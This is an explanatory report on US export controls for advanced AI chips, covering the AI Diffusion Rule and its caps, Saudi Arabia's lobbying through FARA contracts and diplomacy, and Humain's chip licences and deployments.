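# Saudi Arabia's lobbying over the AI Diffusion Rule and its US chip deals

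## The US rules that stood between Saudi Arabia and advanced AI chips

Saudi Arabia wants to become a major centre of artificial intelligence (AI), and the chips best suited to that work come from American companies, above all Nvidia. Since November 2023 those companies have needed a US government licence to export their most powerful chips to the kingdom. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a limit on the total the country could receive. The Trump administration abandoned that limit in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with it, but kept the earlier licence requirement. Meanwhile, the kingdom sought easier access to the chips and announced very large purchases, which still depended on US export licences.

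The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. The main Saudi buyer is Humain, a state AI company that the kingdom launched in May 2025 to run data centres and develop AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns it.

### Why the number of chips matters, and why US law reaches them

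An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running huge quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Federal Register text of the Diffusion Rule. Answering a single user's question afterwards takes far less computation, but a service with millions of users also needs large numbers of chips. A country can do research and run modest services with a few hundred advanced chips, but it needs tens of thousands to train a leading model or sell computing to the world.

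Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, so a chip can reach Riyadh without passing through the United States. US law still covers it. The Export Administration Regulations apply to exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. Their foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in plants that depend on American equipment. A Saudi company that wanted to resell its chips to a neighbour could therefore also need US permission.

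### The 2023 licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for countries also on its lists of close partners. The extension took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4, the group for missile-technology concerns.

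BIS adopted a presumption of approval for licence applications for destinations outside Macau and group D:5, which consists of China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The presumption did not cover buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in those places. BIS set no limit on quantity, but the licence requirement let the US government see each sale and refuse it or attach conditions. The government was still concerned about China. The same 2023 rule required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries, because such firms could otherwise build data centres abroad and train their models there.

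To decide which chips needed a licence, BIS introduced a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip can handle several sizes, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the doubling, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. This is well above 4,800, where the main control starts. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

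### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement depending on the destination. Commentators soon described the result as three tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could generally buy without a licence once they had certified that they would meet certain conditions. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and group D:5. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, labels these destinations Tier 3 and puts every remaining country in Tier 2. Tier 2 had about 150 members, including India, Israel and Switzerland. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm,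 pointed out that it also included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates despite their heavy spending on AI.

BIS capped each Tier 2 country's installed base at 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of licence applications up to the cap, and its policy was to deny those beyond it. Chips that broke down or left the country would no longer count toward the cap.

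A Saudi buyer had several ways to obtain chips outside the basic cap, or to raise it:

| Route | Allowance in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Basic country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
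| National validated end user, per company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 319,900 |

To use the small-order exemption, the exporter had to sell directly to the final owner, and the buyer had to certify that it was still under its annual limit.

A government that gave Washington adequate assurances about protecting the chips could have its country cap raised by up to 100 per cent. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these assurances as arrangements to align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. No government had secured such an arrangement by late July 2025, when the official list of qualifying countries, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), was still empty.

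Validated end users are companies that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule then split it into universal and national status. Companies from Tier 1 countries could seek universal status, which let them build data centres across most of the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A Saudi company could apply only for national status, which came with a separate allowance for each company in each country. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a law firm briefing, gives the maximum allowance as 320,000 advanced chips, in line with the conversion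 above.

These routes made the rule less strict than the figure of 50,000 chips alone suggests. National allowances did not count against the country cap, and BIS allowed several approved companies to operate in one country. A single Saudi firm that passed the vetting could have installed more than six times the basic national cap by 2027, and an American cloud company could also have built in the kingdom. But applicants faced a review by several US agencies and had to disclose business ties with government and military organisations in China and the other arms-embargoed countries, a sensitive requirement for a kingdom with Chinese technology partners. Large-scale access would therefore have depended on security commitments, and the cap would have constrained only buyers who could not or would not make them.

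### What the rule was for, and the case against it

BIS wanted to keep the most capable AI models, and the means of making them, away from China and other adversaries. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. It argued that a worldwide licence requirement was the best guard against diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country the US has not approved. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise treats diversion through third countries as central to the rule's logic. The rule's designers also meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. This second aim was the greater threat to Saudi Arabia, which had cheap energy and planned to host the world's computing.

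BIS chose the chip limits with AI training in mind. It set the allowance for national validated end users about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, and it expected buyers under the ordinary cap to develop models "short of the frontier". The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years for a training run of that size, and the full country cap of 49,900 would need about two months. The cap would therefore have allowed such a run in Saudi Arabia if all 49,900 chips were in one cluster, but the larger runs that leading developers moved on to would have been increasingly out of reach.

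The American chip industry objected early, with Nvidia among the rule's opponents from the day it was announced (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). In formal comments in April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and said BIS had written it without accurate data or industry expertise (SIA, 2025). It rejected BIS's assurance that the controls applied only to frontier AI, saying the rule set worldwide quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use.

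That last complaint is partly right. Every H100 fell under the licensing system, including those in hospitals and universities, and the ban on distributors would have complicated even exempt orders. But an exemption of 1,700 H100s a year is generous for a hospital. The quotas mainly threatened buyers of very large clusters, who were also the industry's most valuable customers.

CSIS argued that the caps would in effect shrink as hardware improved, a criticism TrendForce also reported. BIS had fixed the country cap for three years, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The cap allowed about 50,000 H100s, or about 25,000 chips twice as powerful. The country would have the same computing power either way, but it would fall behind places whose computing power was growing. BIS evidently saw the problem, since it let the allowance for national validated end users rise eightfold between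 early 2025 and 2027, though not the country cap.

US partners and allies, as well as industry, protested the AI Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What changed in May 2025, and what did not

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and that the department planned to rescind the rule and replace it later. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block. But Nextgov reported that the department also issued guidance that day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, and that it planned to warn about letting American chips train Chinese AI models.

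Commerce's press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the episode a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It notes that Commerce had published two versions of the release, a web page in which it "announced" a rescission and a PDF dated a day earlier in which it "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and itself counted as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

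The formal rescission took eighteen months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A different rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and restored the earlier licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

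Exporters could not ship advanced chips freely to Saudi Arabia at any point in this sequence. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 list of country groups with a worldwide licence requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing it, the 2023 rules applied again in practice. Singapore, which was not on the 2023 list, avoided a licence requirement for eighteen months, but Saudi Arabia avoided only the cap and lost the prospect of the small-order exemption. Washington went back to deciding large Saudi purchases case by case, with no published ceiling or formula for earning more. The kingdom therefore had more to gain from a good relationship with the administration in office, but was less certain of what it would receive.

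The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a condition that will affect Saudi data centres. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from getting around the chip restrictions through remote access, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not hold them. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence, wherever the data centre is, if they know that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which is already in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

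## What filings, public statements and press reports show about Saudi lobbying

Saudi Arabia was pressing Washington for advanced chips before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, because its purchases already needed US licences. Most of the evidence of Saudi lobbying concerns licences for particular purchases, and there is much less evidence that the kingdom campaigned against the rule itself.

### Requests for chips before the rule

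In June 2024 Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, met Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, in Washington. According to his ministry's summary, *Saudi Minister of Communications and Information Technology Meets with U.S. Secretary* (MCIT, 2024), they discussed the digital economy and the faster growth of modern technologies. Such summaries are good evidence that a meeting took place, but governments write them in general terms, so they show little about what either official asked for.

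Saudi officials were more open that September at GAIN, the kingdom's AI summit in Riyadh. Abdulrahman Tariq Habib, a deputy chief executive of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, told CNBC that he expected access to Nvidia's best chips "within the next year". He meant the H200, then the company's most powerful model. He said access would "ease business between Saudi and U.S." Newsio republished the interview as *Saudi Arabia expects to get access to Nvidia's high performance chips*. Habib was making a forecast and did not describe any negotiation.

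The main source on the negotiation itself is Semafor's *US closer to green lighting Nvidia chips for Saudi Arabia* (2024), which relies on unnamed people. Some who worked for Habib's authority said the country was trying to satisfy US security demands to get the chips as soon as possible. Others with knowledge of Saudi policy said the government had limited its dealings with Chinese firms but was keeping China as an option in case Washington cut it off, which amounts to a concession with an implied threat. The Commerce Department would not discuss specific licences, and Nvidia declined to comment.

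### Little on record against the rule itself

The Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule four months after the summit. There is little public record of Saudi officials objecting to it by name between then and May 2025. Alswaha discussed investment and partnerships in AI and cloud computing with the heads of large companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia, Major Tech Companies Discuss Expanding Future AI Partnerships* (2025). This is a guess, but the rule may well have come up, since it limited what foreign companies could build in the kingdom.

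The most direct claim comes from Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She told Goldman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*, that the kingdom had been "lobbying consistently" since Trump took office to get off the restricted list. Egan follows the subject closely, but she offered no names, dates or documents in the article. Getting off the restricted list could mean leaving Tier 2 or leaving the older list of countries that need a licence, where Saudi Arabia remains.

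### What the lobbying contracts disclose

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) makes people paid to influence US policy for a foreign government or other foreign principal disclose their work. Four contracts from 2025 bear on the question:

| Saudi client | US firm | Date of contract | Monthly fee | Stated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | 14 March | $31,500 | Export controls on the university's supercomputer |
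| Embassy in Washington | Ballard Partners | 31 March | $60,000 | Communications strategy, events and outreach |
| Embassy in Washington | Hogan Lovells | 20 May (renewal letter) | $200,000 | Legal and policy advice, mainly on Congress |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck | 7 October | $100,000 | Advocacy on the fund's transactions |

KAUST's is the only one of the four whose stated subject is export controls. The Saudi state owns and finances the university, and the crown prince directs it, according to Brownstein's FARA filing for KAUST (2025). On the form, the firm described its task only as government relations services. Under the statement of work attached to the contract, Brownstein would establish how BIS export controls affected KAUST's Shaheen supercomputer and prepare messages about the university's record of working within Commerce Department rules.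 It would also support KAUST's communications with the department, BIS, the Trump administration and Congress. The trade publication O'Dwyer's reported in *Brownstein Backs King Abdullah US Tech Push* (2025) that the team of six included Mimi Burke, who had worked at the US embassy in Saudi Arabia for two decades.

Brownstein's lobbying concerned chips, but the firm undertook only to resolve "short term specific issues" with one supercomputer, and the statement of work does not name the Diffusion Rule. The machine's size also suggests that the rule was not the main obstacle. In October 2025 KAUST took ownership of 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips from the manufacturer HPE, under licence conditions set by BIS, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*. Each GH200 contains one H100-class processor, so the order came to roughly 44 million TPP.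 That is more than the rule's small-order exemption allowed in a year, but less than 6 per cent of the basic Saudi cap. KAUST would have needed a licence with or without the rule. It is unclear whether Brownstein helped KAUST get one, because the university's announcement does not date the licence and BIS could have issued it before the firm started work.

The embassy paid Hogan Lovells, a law firm it had long employed, much more for broader work. The firm's retainer was $2.4 million for 2025. In its FARA filing (2025), Hogan Lovells said it focused mainly on developments in Congress. It listed economic reform, regional security, counter-terrorism and sanctions among its subjects, but not chips or export controls. The firm could still have worked on them under its general mandate to advise on regulation, but Congress, its main focus, does not decide export licence applications.

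Ballard Partners offered closer ties to the president. Its founder, Brian Ballard, reportedly raised more than $50 million for Trump's 2024 campaign, and the firm once employed both Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Pam Bondi, who became attorney general. *Foreign Interests Are Paying Millions to a Trump-Linked Lobbying Firm* (Moore, 2026) describes the firm's embassy contract as covering communications, events and outreach. A government might hire such a firm for help with almost anything, so the contract is weak evidence of lobbying on chips in particular.

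The PIF contract's timing is the most suggestive of a link to the chip deals. The contract began on 12 October 2025, about five weeks before Humain's first large approval, and ran for five months at a total of $500,000 plus expenses. Brownstein's FARA filing for the fund (2025) describes the work as education and advocacy before the federal government for the fund's "transactions or potential transactions". These could include chip purchases, since the PIF owns Humain. But the fund invests widely in the United States, and the contract names no transaction. Brownstein also filed it as an update to an existing relationship, so the fund did not hire the firm specifically for the November talks.

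FARA filings leave out much of this kind of influence. The contracts show what a firm agreed to do, while its meetings appear in separate reports every six months. Diplomats and foreign officials need not register when they speak for their own government, so a minister can ask the commerce secretary for chips without the request appearing in the register. Nvidia also does not register under FARA when it lobbies for its own sales, even if a Saudi buyer benefits. The embassy's contract with Hogan Lovells also treats the firm's work product as diplomatic archives protected from disclosure.

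Some work with Saudi connections falls under domestic lobbying rules rather than FARA. Moore found that Ballard Partners registered the New Era Fund, a US-Saudi defence and aerospace venture, as an ordinary lobbying client and received $1.2 million from it in the second half of 2025. Moore also reports that Bondi told prosecutors in February 2025 to concentrate FARA enforcement on conduct resembling traditional espionage, which reduces the risk to lobbyists of leaving things out of their filings. The fact that most of the Saudi filings don't mention chips is therefore weak evidence that nobody was lobbying for them.

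### Investment pledges and the May 2025 visit

The kingdom's strongest argument was probably its promise of investment. In a January 2025 phone call, the crown prince promised Trump $600 billion of investment in the United States, and by the time Trump visited Riyadh in May, he was seeking $400 billion more, according to Goldman. Before the trip, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were together "dangling" $2 trillion, according to Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025), and advanced technology was high on the agenda.

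On 13 May Trump said that DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre company, planned to invest $20 billion in AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States. DataVolt, Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber also committed $80 billion to technology projects in both countries, Asia Times reported. American AI companies wanted this capital and had been arguing in the Gulf's favour. In January OpenAI urged policymakers to welcome Middle Eastern investment, arguing that the money would otherwise go to China.

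A pledge of this kind gives a president a reason to be helpful, but it is hard to tell how much it achieved. The sums were promises, some of them for things unrelated to AI, and Trump would have wanted them whatever he decided about chips. A Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, which Gulf News ran as *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger*, is better evidence of a negotiation. According to the report, the administration was preparing a deal to give the kingdom more chips from Nvidia and AMD, although some US officials were worried about Saudi ties to China. The two governments were working out the details directly, and the agreement was still at an early stage, according to a summary of the same report in Capital Brief's *Trump administration readies Saudi AI chip deal*. The talks in May concerned how many chips the kingdom could buy, which would have needed settling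 even after the Diffusion Rule had gone.

### Whether Saudi pressure ended the rule

On the day Trump arrived in Riyadh, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The day before, Alswaha had received David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, in the Saudi capital, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's AlSwaha and White House AI advisor David Sachs* (2025). The timing may suggest that the meeting influenced the decision, but it does not establish that.

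The dates do not support that reading well. Semafor's *White House plans to ease Biden-era curbs on chips* (2025), published on 8 May, reported that Trump had already said officials would "soon" ease restrictions on chip sales to the Gulf, and that his team was reworking the whole rule. Alswaha's meeting with Sacks therefore came too late to prompt the decision. The administration also faced a deadline unrelated to the trip. Exporters had to start complying on 15 May, so a government that disliked the rule had to act by then or let it take effect.

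The reasons officials gave for reversing the rule applied to many countries, including Saudi Arabia. In a statement quoted in TechYes' *Nvidia's flattery of Trump wins reversal of AI chip limits*, the Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

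Sacks came closest to naming the kingdom as a reason for dropping the rule. At the Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum in Riyadh on 13 May, he said that the spread of American technology was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all". He also said there had been a great deal of misunderstanding about chip diversion, Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. His remarks show that the White House was comfortable with Saudi purchases, or wanted its hosts to think so, but not that Saudi officials had persuaded it to drop the rule. In the same session, Alswaha spoke about digital skills, economic change and partnership with the United States, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*, but his reported remarks do not mention the rule.

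American companies, by contrast, had opposed the rule openly for months. Nvidia, Microsoft and others "pushed back hard", arguing that it would stifle innovation and economic growth, according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025). The Commerce Department used nearly the same words when it dropped the rule. How it did so also fits the companies' aims better than Saudi Arabia's. The administration could have satisfied Saudi Arabia alone by moving it into Tier 1, or by accepting its security assurances and doubling its cap. Instead, it stopped enforcing the rule everywhere, which also freed American chip makers from quotas across Tier 2.

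Some Gulf influence is still likely. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, judged in *Trump's AI Gamble Gulf Reshapes US Tech Strategy* that the administration killed the rule "in part" to allow exports of advanced chips to the Gulf powers. But the US could have wanted to sell to the Gulf without a successful Saudi campaign, and the UAE was offering much the same attractions at the same time. At most, the evidence supports the view that Saudi demand and money strengthened a case that American industry was already winning.

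### Influence on the later licences

Saudi Arabia had more room to bargain once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone. According to *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, administration officials had suggested that agreements between governments could shape its replacement, perhaps as part of wider trade talks. Investment pledges and personal relationships matter more in such negotiations than under a published cap on chip exports.

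In October 2025 Alswaha and the Saudi ambassador, Princess Reema bint Bandar, met Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary. They discussed AI and advanced technologies, according to MCIT's *Minister of Communications Meets with U.S. Secretary of Commerce* (2025), which does not mention chips. They also met Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, at the White House, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses with White House Officials Strengthening Saudi-U.S. Partnership in AI* (2025).

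Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was more explicit, saying later that month that he was confident Washington would clear the sale of advanced chips because his company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy from Huawei (Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025)). Three weeks later he was on his way to the White House as part of a mission to persuade the administration to grant access to the chips, according to Bloomberg's *MBS's Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025). This is the most direct description of Saudi lobbying for chips in the press reports. By then the two governments had been negotiating for months and Riyadh had submitted an operational plan for using the chips, according to *Buying a brain* in Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine.

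Amin's trip coincided with the crown prince's visit to Washington. On 19 November the crown prince and Trump appeared at an investment forum there with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department approved Humain's first large purchase the same week. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the approval followed a new AI partnership agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia and depended on security and reporting conditions.

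The case for Saudi influence is much stronger here than it was for the rule. Humain asked for a particular permission, offered guarantees to get it, and received it during a visit by its chairman, the crown prince. But the department approved an equal quantity for G42, an AI company in the UAE, in the same announcement. Kamil Dimmich, a fund manager quoted in Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025), said both companies had capital and good relationships with Nvidia and the US government. The matching approvals suggest a common policy towards the Gulf, and the crown prince's visit may have influenced the date more than the amount. Humain had waited six months since the May announcements in Riyadh, so the pledges and goodwill of that month had not been enough to secure a licence quickly.

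## What was announced, what was licensed and what was installed

Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the United States has publicly licensed the equivalent of 35,000. By late 2026 the company had some Nvidia and AMD systems running in Saudi Arabia, although nearly everything known about them comes from Humain and its suppliers.

### The announcements

Humain's first two chip agreements date from 13 May 2025, when Trump was in Riyadh. NVIDIA (2025) described a first phase of 18,000 GB300s in a plan for several hundred thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. AMD (2025), Nvidia's main competitor, announced a separate network of computing centres. The next agreements came on 19 November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, when HUMAIN (2025) set out a larger Nvidia plan and deals with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Elon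 Musk's AI company, xAI.

| Date | Partner | Stated size | Location | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Nvidia | Several hundred thousand GPUs, up to 500 megawatts (MW) | Saudi Arabia | Five years |
| May 2025 | AMD | 500 MW, up to $10 billion | Saudi Arabia and the US | Five years |
| November 2025 | Nvidia | Up to 600,000 GPUs | Saudi Arabia and the US | Three years |
| November 2025 | xAI | Several data centres, the largest over 500 MW | Saudi Arabia | Not stated |
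| November 2025 | AWS | Up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs | Riyadh | Not stated |

These figures cannot be added together. The xAI agreement also covers the 18,000 GB300s from May, since Humain named xAI as its partner in launching that first cluster. Humain did not make clear whether the 150,000 GPUs for AWS are part of the 600,000, or whether the xAI site is part of the 500 MW it had already planned with Nvidia.

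*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) states that Humain planned to purchase 600,000 chips, but the company's own commitment was looser. It spoke of deploying "up to" 600,000 across data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and did not say how many would go to each country. The split matters because chips that stay in the United States need no export licence and do not add to Saudi Arabia's domestic computing power.

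AMD's $10 billion is likewise the most that it and Humain would invest together in both countries, not the value of an order. AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks to its plans. Such warnings are routine in company announcements, but this one was relevant because neither AMD nor Nvidia could ship to Humain without permission.

Humain has made smaller agreements too. Fortune (2025) reported that it signed a partnership with the chip designer Qualcomm. According to American Bazaar, it also formed a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, which was to start with a 100 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia. The first customer was Luma AI, a video-generation start-up. Humain had led a $900 million funding round in Luma, so some of the early demand for Saudi computing came from a company it was helping to finance.

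### Six months of waiting, then one approval

By August 2025 Humain had broken ground on data centres in Riyadh and Dammam but was still trying to obtain chips for them. It expected both sites to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). On 18 November the company still had no clearance for the chips.

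The US government did not fully explain the wait in public, but the UAE's experience suggests that Saudi Arabia was not the only country to face one. The UAE reached an AI agreement with Washington in May 2025, but the Commerce Department was still slow to approve chips for G42, as Fortune noted. The department approved chips for American firms first. In October it licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other US customers to use in the UAE, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Approval was harder for a Gulf state company, and Saudi Arabia did not reach its own AI agreement with the United States until the crown prince's visit.

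The U.S. Department of Commerce called the US-Saudi AI partnership a landmark agreement but did not describe its terms when it announced the chip approvals. The partnership provided a political basis for exports, which still had to go through the licensing process. It may still have lasting value for the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that Humain's and G42's deals rested on agreements between governments, and he expected them to survive a change of leadership at Nvidia.

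On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The limit is on computing power, not the number of chips, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explained. If Humain chose a chip twice as powerful as the GB300, it could import only 17,500.

Amin, Humain's chief executive, wrote that the company had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest GPUs, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The approval may have been complete for the chips Humain wanted first, but it fell far short of the company's plans:

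35,000 ÷ 600,000 = 5.8 per cent

The licence covers a larger share of the chips meant for Saudi Arabia than of the full 600,000, because some of those are meant for the United States. If half of them went there, the licence would cover about 12 per cent of the rest. Humain would need permission for many more chips in either case.

Humain's customers were more confident than these numbers justify. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, told Semafor in early 2026 that "the biggest uncertainty that was there is gone". That fairly described the change since the previous autumn, when Humain had no licence. But Luma depends on Humain for money and computing, and the approval did not settle whether the next several hundred thousand chips would be approved.

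No later licence for Humain or any other large Saudi buyer appears to be public. One could exist, because the US government normally keeps individual export licences confidential and chose to announce the November approval.

### The licence against the old cap

Humain's full licence would have exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's basic limit for Saudi Arabia. Nvidia rates each GB300 GPU at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. This rate already counts multiplications and additions separately, so multiplying 15,000 by the bit length of 4 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000. Under the export rules, that is nearly four times the TPP of an H100. The first cluster of 18,000 GPUs comes to 1.08 billion TPP, and the full licence to 2.1 billion.

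| Limit under the Diffusion Rule | First cluster (18,000 GB300s) | Full licence (35,000 GB300s) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic country cap, 0.79 billion TPP | 1.4 times the limit | 2.7 times the limit |
| Country cap after government assurances, 1.58 billion | 68% of the limit | 1.3 times the limit |
| National validated end user, end of 2025, 1.58 billion | 68% of the limit | 1.3 times the limit |
| National validated end user, 2027, 5.06 billion | 21% of the limit | 41% of the limit |

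So the rule would not necessarily have stopped the purchase. If Humain had passed the vetting for a national validated end user, it could have installed the first cluster by the end of 2025 and everything in the licence by 2027. The end of the rule gave it the chance to get these chips without that status, through a licence negotiated with the administration. But the 600,000 chips in the larger plan would come to 36 billion TPP at GB300 performance, about seven times what the rule would have allowed one approved company in 2027. Humain could have fitted that plan within the rule only by putting most of the chips in the United States or leaving other approved companies, such as AWS, to build much of it.

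These results depend on the number size used for scoring and on what counts as one GB300. The export formula uses whichever number size gives the highest score, which for the GB300 is 4 bits, a format used mainly to run finished models. At 8 bits the chip scores about 40,000, which would have put the first cluster just under the basic cap. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for both a single GPU and a module that holds two, and the Commerce Department did not say which it meant. The table counts single GPUs because Humain described its first cluster as "18,000 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs". If the department meant modules, the licence covers twice as many GPUs.

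### What has arrived

Amin announced the first Nvidia shipment in a LinkedIn post with a photograph on 29 December 2025, less than six weeks after the authorization. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) relied on that post. The post is reasonable evidence that chips arrived, since Humain had just received permission and had little reason to invent a delivery, but it does not show how much of its allowance the company had used.

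At the end of August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced at LEAP, a technology fair in Riyadh, that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). All three have a commercial interest in the project.

AMD had promised "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026, meaning several quintillion operations a second. AMD rates one MI355X at about a hundredth of an exaflop in 4-bit calculations, so a few hundred chips would provide that capacity. The MI355X is far above the threshold for export controls, so if AMD shipped the chips lawfully, BIS must have licensed them, either as part of Humain's November allowance or in a separate approval that it never announced.

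Humain also launched an AI cloud service in the kingdom on Nvidia's HGX B300 servers, which use GPUs of the same generation as the GB300. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce was among the first customers and used the service for inspections, business registration and fraud detection, according to Middle East AI News, a newsletter written partly with AI that relays Humain's figures. Humain put utilisation above 90 per cent, but this is limited evidence of strong demand because the newsletter described the cluster as a small fraction of what Humain had committed to build. The company planned to reach about 35 MW of this capacity by mid-2027.

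That is small compared with the two sites of up to 100 MW each that Humain had hoped to open by the middle of 2026. The comparison is not exact, because the older figures were maximums for whole sites and the newer one covers only the Nvidia cloud service. There is also no clear public report that the cluster of 18,000 GB300s, the main part of the May 2025 announcement, is running.

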